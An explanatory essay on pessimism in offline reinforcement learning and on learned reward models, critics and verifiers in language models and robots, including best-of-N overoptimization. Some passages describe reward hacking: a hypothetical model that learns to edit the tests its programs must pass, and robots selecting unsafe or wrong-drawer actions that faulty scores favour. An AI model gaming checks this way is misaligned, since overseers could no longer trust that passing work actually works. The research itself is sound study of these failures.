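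A designer can't tell from the log which setting is best. The loading bay route has the best average in the log, so scoring each setting on that data would lead to the wrong choice. Trying each policy in the building would reveal the mistake, but offline learning is meant to avoid such trials.

In benchmark studies, researchers can run every candidate in the simulator. For IQL, Kostrikov and colleagues used τ = 0.9 and β = 10 in the mazes, but τ = 0.7 and β = 3 for walking and running. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) found that IQL's total return fell by 16.2% when τ was too high, 17.2% without reward rescaling, and 14.4% with a different policy learning rate. When to stop training also matters, since Kumar and colleagues saw BEAR's performance sometimes decline in long runs.

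### Inheriting the data's faults

With α = 5, CQL takes the main corridor because the operators usually did. Very strong pessimism makes the policy imitate the operators, including their bad habits. If they regularly cut a corner close to the stairs, none of the four methods discourages it, because the action is familiar. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) mixed expert data with random data for two simulated robots and found that CQL's performance fell as the share of random data rose.

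In *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Oh (2026) try to use milder pessimism. Their method, CPQL, keeps CQL's penalty but replaces the usual one-step target with a weighted average of targets that follow the recorded episode for one, two, three or more steps before using the critic's estimate. The target that follows n steps has weight (1 − λ)λⁿ⁻¹.

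Longer targets contain more recorded rewards and less of the critic's opinion, so errors build up less. In the earlier calculation, an average error of c at each maximum grew into a bias of γc/(1 − γ), which is 66 for c = 0.67 and γ = 0.99. With these averaged targets, the same calculation gives

b = γ(1 − λ)c/(1 − γ)

With λ = 0.9, the bias is a tenth as large, or about 6.6.

The drawback is that the critic now estimates the value of a mixture of policies instead of the learned policy alone. The mixture follows the behaviour policy with probability λ and the learned policy otherwise. Kim and Oh prove that it does at least as well as the behaviour policy, but with λ = 0.9 it still follows the behaviour policy nine times out of ten.

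In the reported experiments, CPQL consistently beat methods with one-step targets on D4RL. CQL's results depend heavily on its penalty weight α, while CPQL worked well over a wide range of values. CPQL also avoided the usual drop in performance at the start of online training, which suggests that some of that drop comes from overly pessimistic estimates and not just from overestimates.

### Familiar actions in unfamiliar states

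All of these methods apply their caution in states from the dataset. CQL lowers estimates only there, and IQL fits its values only there.

BCQ goes slightly further by giving more weight to the lower of two critics' estimates, which makes the agent avoid actions that lead to states where the critics disagree. But every next state used in training comes from the log, so this can steer the agent away from rarely recorded states, not unrecorded ones.

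Suppose the robot now works in a new building and arrives at the top of a staircase. The log contains no staircases but thousands of examples of driving forward. BCQ's generative model will probably output driving forward, because it must output some action and operators usually drove forward. CQL's penalty has mostly raised the value of driving forward, since it is the usual recorded action. IQL's policy has learned to imitate it. Pessimism about unfamiliar actions gives no protection here, because the dangerous action is the most familiar one.

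CQL's estimates for mixed traffic in Duan and colleagues' roundabout experiment point the same way.

Keeping to recorded actions reduces the number of unfamiliar states that the robot reaches through its own choices, but not those with outside causes. Once the robot is in an unfamiliar state, the right response may be an action that was never needed in the recorded situations.

### Low predicted reward is not low risk

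Pessimism can work against safety by discouraging protective actions that are missing from the data. For example, if operators never had to use an emergency stop, the log contains no emergency stops. BCQ and BEAR then exclude the action, CQL lowers its value, and IQL never learns to take it. These methods don't distinguish missing actions that would cause an accident from those that would prevent one.

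Familiar actions can also carry risks that don't show up in an average. Suppose one route returns 10 on 999 trips out of 1,000 and −500 on the remaining trip, when the robot hits someone. Its average is 9.49, so an agent that maximizes expected return prefers it to a harmless route worth 9. Using a lower bound on the average doesn't change this, because the average really is higher. There is also a 61% chance that a log of 500 trips on the risky route contains no accident.

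The CQL paper also proves that, with high probability, the new policy's expected return is at most ζ below that of the behaviour policy, and calls this "safe policy improvement". The part of ζ that comes from limited data shrinks with the square root of the number of recorded visits, so halving it takes four times as much data. "Safe" here refers only to expected return, so a policy that causes more accidents but delivers more parcels can satisfy the guarantee.

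Using a separate cost critic to predict harm avoids combining accidents and parcels in one estimate, but the pessimism then has to be reversed. CQL's penalty lowers estimates for actions missing from the data. In a cost critic, this would make those actions look harmless, so designers have to raise the estimates instead.

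## Do today's language models and robots have the same weakness?

Today's language models and robots share this weakness only in part. Many of those from 2025 and 2026 train or run with a network that scores their outputs. A system that picks the highest-scoring output tends to pick outputs whose scores are too high, as Q-learning does. But language-model training often leaves out bootstrapping, which made errors grow in offline critics, and at least one prominent robot system leaves it out too.

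### What each score stands for

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the reward usually comes at the end of the answer. Several kinds of network score such text or a robot's camera images, but only some are value functions in the strict sense.

| Component | What its score stands for | Value function? |
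|---|---|---|
| Critic in PPO training | Reward to expect if the current model continues from here | Yes, V |
| Reward model | Quality of a whole answer | No, it supplies the reward |
| Process reward model | Quality of one step in a partial answer | Depends on its labels |
| Verifier | Whether an answer or action passes a check | Usually not |
| Robot critic | Return to expect from a state or action | Yes, V or Q |
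| Robot reward model | Progress or success, judged from images | No, it supplies the reward |

*Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) explains that the reward model, which serves as a proxy for answer quality, stays fixed during training. The critic keeps changing because it has to track how much reward the current language model can expect.

Process reward models are harder to classify because the answer depends on their training labels. If the labels record whether each step is correct, a sound first step in a very hard problem should score near 1. If they record how often a language model reaches the right answer from that step, the network is a value function for that language model, and the same step should score near 0.

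### Critics in language-model training

PPO uses the critic only as a baseline for judging each token. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, studied a common version in which a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and there is no discounting. The critic's target at each token is built from the differences

δ_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

The algorithm adds these up from token t to the end of the answer, then adds V(s_t). Each of the critic's predictions appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel and the target is just the final reward. The runaway growth seen in offline critics therefore can't happen in this version. Other settings keep some predictions in the target, but PPO still doesn't take a maximum over possible tokens.

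Li and colleagues found a different error, which they call value flattening. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small language model, on maths problems. To estimate the true value of a partial answer, they had the model finish it several times and counted how often the result was correct. These values often changed sharply from one reasoning step to the next, but the critic's predictions hardly changed and sometimes moved in the wrong direction. Such a critic overestimates the value after a mistake and underestimates it after a breakthrough, so it gives PPO little information about which step mattered.

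One suggested cause is that every token in an answer has the same target, R. For an answer of T tokens with predictions v_t and average prediction v̄, the critic's loss splits into two parts:

(1/T) Σ (v_t − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + (1/T) Σ (v_t − v̄)²

The last term penalizes any variation within an answer. This can't be the whole explanation, because *TPPO* (2026) shows that the same kind of loss, averaged over all the answers a model might give, is smallest when each prediction equals the true chance of success. The penalty matters when the critic hasn't yet learned to tell partial answers apart, which is hard because neighbouring ones share almost all their text. Li and colleagues trained the critic on only three well-separated tokens per answer. Its squared error fell by 36% at a point 30% of the way through the answer, 11% at 60% and 21% at 90%, and the language model also became better at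 reasoning.

Many developers avoid the critic by using GRPO. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) describes how this method compares several answers to the same prompt. If four answers earn 1, 0, 0 and 1, the average is 0.5, so training makes the two answers above it more likely and the other two less likely. This involves no bootstrapping, but if a learned reward model wrongly gives one of the bad answers a 1, GRPO reinforces that answer too. Scoring answers with a program that compares the final number with a known solution avoids this particular error.

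Critics haven't disappeared. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) reports that methods with a value model learn from fewer samples than methods without one.

### Choosing the best of N answers

Learned scores also influence what a finished model outputs. In best-of-N selection, the model writes N answers, a reward model scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks all answers correctly is always optimal for best-of-N selection. If the returned answers get worse as N grows, scoring errors must therefore be the cause.

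Suppose that 30% of a model's answers are correct and score 5, 69% are plainly wrong and score 1, and 1% are long, impressive and wrong, and score 9. The system returns a correct answer if the sample contains at least one correct answer and no impressive wrong one, which has probability 0.99^N − 0.69^N:

| N | Chance of returning a correct answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30% |
| 4 | 73% |
| 10 | 88% |
| 100 | 37% |
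| 500 | 0.7% |

This reward model ranks a correct answer above a wrong one in 69 of 70 comparisons, so it would score very well on an ordinary accuracy test. But when it picks from 500 candidates, it nearly always picks a wrong answer.

This effect is called reward-model overoptimization. The standard reference, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), reports that the true quality of the chosen answer first rises and then falls as N grows.

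*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) shows with a formula that accuracy can level off instead of falling as the number of answers grows, if the scorer only passes or fails them. Suppose that 10% of answers are correct, and that the scorer passes 90% of the correct ones and 20% of the wrong ones. A third of the answers that pass are then correct. Accuracy rises from 10% with one answer to 31% with eight, and never exceeds a third.

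Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) work out in *Whether or Where?* when graded scores cause a decline. If the errors are Gaussian and independent of quality, a larger N never hurts on average, because huge errors are so rare that a very high score is still evidence of a good answer. If extreme errors are more common, a very high score eventually stops being evidence of quality, and the chosen answer is no better than a random one. It can be worse than random if bad answers also have larger errors than good ones.

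### How often quality falls

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, tested best-of-N selection with up to 512 answers per question from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, another small language model. They also tried a remedy based on pessimism. They trained a second network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical answers, and treated a large error as a sign that an answer was unusual. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best N and at N = 512.

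| Selection by | School maths (GSM8K) | Harder maths (MATH-500) | Mixed reasoning (BigBench-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward score | 79.3 → 71.5 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 17.3 → 1.7 |
| Typicality alone | 81.3 → 80.3 | 13.6 → 11.9 | 22.9 → 22.1 |
| Both | 82.6 → 81.1 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 18.5 → 11.0 |

In one example, the reward model ranked a detailed solution with an arithmetic mistake first among 1,000 answers. The penalty moved that solution to 996th place. On the two harder sets, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most typical answer worked best.

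Yu and colleagues attribute the decline to answers unlike the reward model's training data. Their evidence is indirect, because the second network learned from Llama's own answers to school maths problems, not from that training data. The top-scoring wrong solution also didn't follow the required format, so some of the improvement may come from choosing answers in the right format.

Gui and colleagues found that such failures were rare in a broader test of 65 pairs of tasks and reward models, with 32 answers per prompt. In six pairs, all involving writing code, the top-scoring eighth of answers were correct less often than the average answer. With two of these reward models, accuracy fell by about 17 percentage points by N = 32. It fell by 8 points with Nemotron-340B, so a very large reward model isn't necessarily safe.

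The same researchers also had four reward models choose among up to 256 answers to GSM8K and MATH-500 problems, and found no statistically clear decline in answer quality when the reward models saw both question and answer. Yu and colleagues did find a decline on GSM8K, but they used other reward models and another model to write the answers. Whether quality falls therefore depends on the combination of models, and a test with 32 answers doesn't show what would happen with 500.

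### Unfamiliar problems

*Retrieval-Augmented Process Reward Model for Generalizable Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) distinguishes two ways an input can be unfamiliar to a process reward model, which scores the steps of a solution. The question may be harder than those in the training data, or a different language model may have written the steps. Both are common because developers use process reward models on new problems and with new language models.

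According to the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), process reward models trained on GSM8K or MATH do well on fairly simple problems but are less accurate on questions at the level of AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. The survey also cites a test in which the accuracy of a reward model for whole answers fell from 72.3% on familiar prompts and answers to 65.7% when researchers replaced some words in the answers with random ones. These results show that the scores become less reliable, but not whether they become too high, because a scorer can also lose accuracy by underrating good answers.

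*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) trained a scorer against a second model that learned to write errors the scorer would miss. When this scorer guided a language model's problem-solving, accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher than with the best existing process reward model, and 5.3 points higher on unfamiliar tasks. The larger gain on unfamiliar tasks suggests ordinary scorers had missed more errors there. In Go, however, similar training stopped known attacks but not new ones.

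### A robot that learns from a value function

The company Physical Intelligence built a robot system with a value function in the strict sense. In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) trained a vision-language-action model to fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso. A separate network takes the camera images and the instruction as input and predicts how many steps remain until success. Each step gives a reward of −1, and a failed attempt gets a large penalty.

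Suppose the network predicts 100 more steps, a value of −100. Ten steps later, it predicts 80 more. The estimated advantage of the actions in between is

−10 + (−80) − (−100) = 10

The robot did 20 steps' worth of work in 10 steps. The system labels each recorded action as good or bad by comparing its advantage with a threshold. The policy then learns to imitate all the recorded actions, with the label as an extra input. When people use the robot, they set the label to "good".

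This design avoids several problems that offline critics have. The value function learns from the observed outcomes of whole episodes, so it doesn't bootstrap. It scores only what the robot or a human operator actually did, and no actor searches for actions that the value function overrates. It can still do harm if it gives a badly folded shirt the high value of a finished one, because it then labels the bad folds as good. But the robot then tries the new policy, people judge the results, and the value function trains on those judgments too.

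On the espresso task and on varied laundry, this practice more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. In a stricter test with one T-shirt, the robot succeeded 97% of the time after two rounds of practice. These results measure the whole system, so they don't show how accurate the value function is with unfamiliar objects. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that a Q-function trained on data from other policies could in principle give better results, but they found their simpler method highly reliable.

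Other recent systems use learned values in ways closer to the earlier failures. *RL Token* (2026) trains an actor and a critic on top of π0.6, the model Amin and colleagues developed theirs from. *V-VLAPS* (2026) uses a value function to guide a robot's search through possible actions while the robot works. In *Best-of-Q* (2026), an agent that works from images and text proposes three actions and takes the one with the highest Q-value. Having few candidates limits the bias. For three equally good actions, the bias is half the largest possible error by Thrun and Schwartz's formula.

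### More candidates, more missed dangers

Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, studied the effect of choosing from more candidate movements. A simulated robot arm had to handle objects without touching obstacles or human hands. At each decision, the policy proposed up to 75 short movements, and a verifier predicted the result of each and scored it for safety and progress. The verifier was a second simulator with deliberate errors, such as misplacing objects by about 10 centimetres or making the arm respond too strongly. It looked only five steps ahead and wasn't a learned critic, so the study tests the effect of selection rather than the errors that real critics make.

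| Over all 60 tasks | Completed safely | Broke a safety rule |
|---|---|---|
| One candidate | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| 75 candidates, faulty verifiers | 47.0% | 9.1% |
| 75 candidates, perfect verifier | 49.8% | 4.5% |

More candidates helped slightly even with faulty verifiers, but most of the possible safety gain was lost. On some tasks, more candidates made the results less safe. On the hardest tasks near human hands, with a verifier that made the arm respond too strongly, safe completions fell from 82% with 30 candidates to 70% with 75. Khattar and colleagues chose these cases because they showed the effect. With only 50 runs at each setting, the drop could also be due to chance.

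Their analysis of single decisions is stronger evidence. They took saved situations with 75 candidate movements each, discarded every movement the verifier predicted to be unsafe, and chose the best of the rest. This rule picked an unsafe movement 95 times when given only the first 5 candidates and 161 times when given all 75. The extra candidates included more unsafe movements that the verifier predicted to be safe, and a stricter rule based on the same predictions couldn't have removed them.

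Choosing randomly among candidates, with higher-scoring ones more likely to be chosen, reduced the harm from some kinds of error. With a verifier that made the arm respond too weakly, safe completions rose from 48.7% to 53.0%. No single setting worked best for every error.

### A wrong estimate or a wrong reward

A robot can also choose a dangerous movement even when its verifier correctly predicts the danger. Khattar and colleagues found cases in which the score for progress outweighed the penalty for breaking a safety rule. Better predictions wouldn't prevent those choices, because the problem is how people weighted safety against progress.

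The same distinction applies to language models. Suppose a model earns a reward whenever its program passes a set of tests, and it learns to edit the tests. A critic that predicts a high reward for this is right, because the designers specified the wrong reward. A more accurate critic would only help the model learn the trick sooner. If instead a reward model trained to recognize working programs gives a high score to one that doesn't work, the estimate is wrong.

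Reward models trained on human ratings can have both faults. If raters prefer long answers, a model that scores long answers highly may predict the ratings well, but the ratings are a poor measure of quality. If the model also gives high scores to long answers that raters would reject, its predictions are wrong too.

Researchers can separate the two faults by replacing the learned score with the exact reward and seeing whether the problem disappears. *CriticHack* (2026) does this with a simulated robot that has to open a particular drawer. When the robot trained on scores from a learned visual reward model, it succeeded more often but also opened the wrong drawer more often. When it trained on the simulator's own success signal, only the successes increased, so the fault lay in the learned scores.

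The reward model ranked successes above attempts that used the wrong drawer. But most failed attempts made little progress and scored low, so attempts that used the wrong drawer scored well above average. For example, if a success scores 0.9, a wrong-drawer attempt 0.7 and the average attempt 0.3, training that compares each attempt with the average encourages both. A check that only tests whether successes score higher than failures would miss this problem.

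Learned rewards can still work well. *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used learned progress scores to train real robots on four tasks, and success rose from about 30% to about 90% within 200 attempts.
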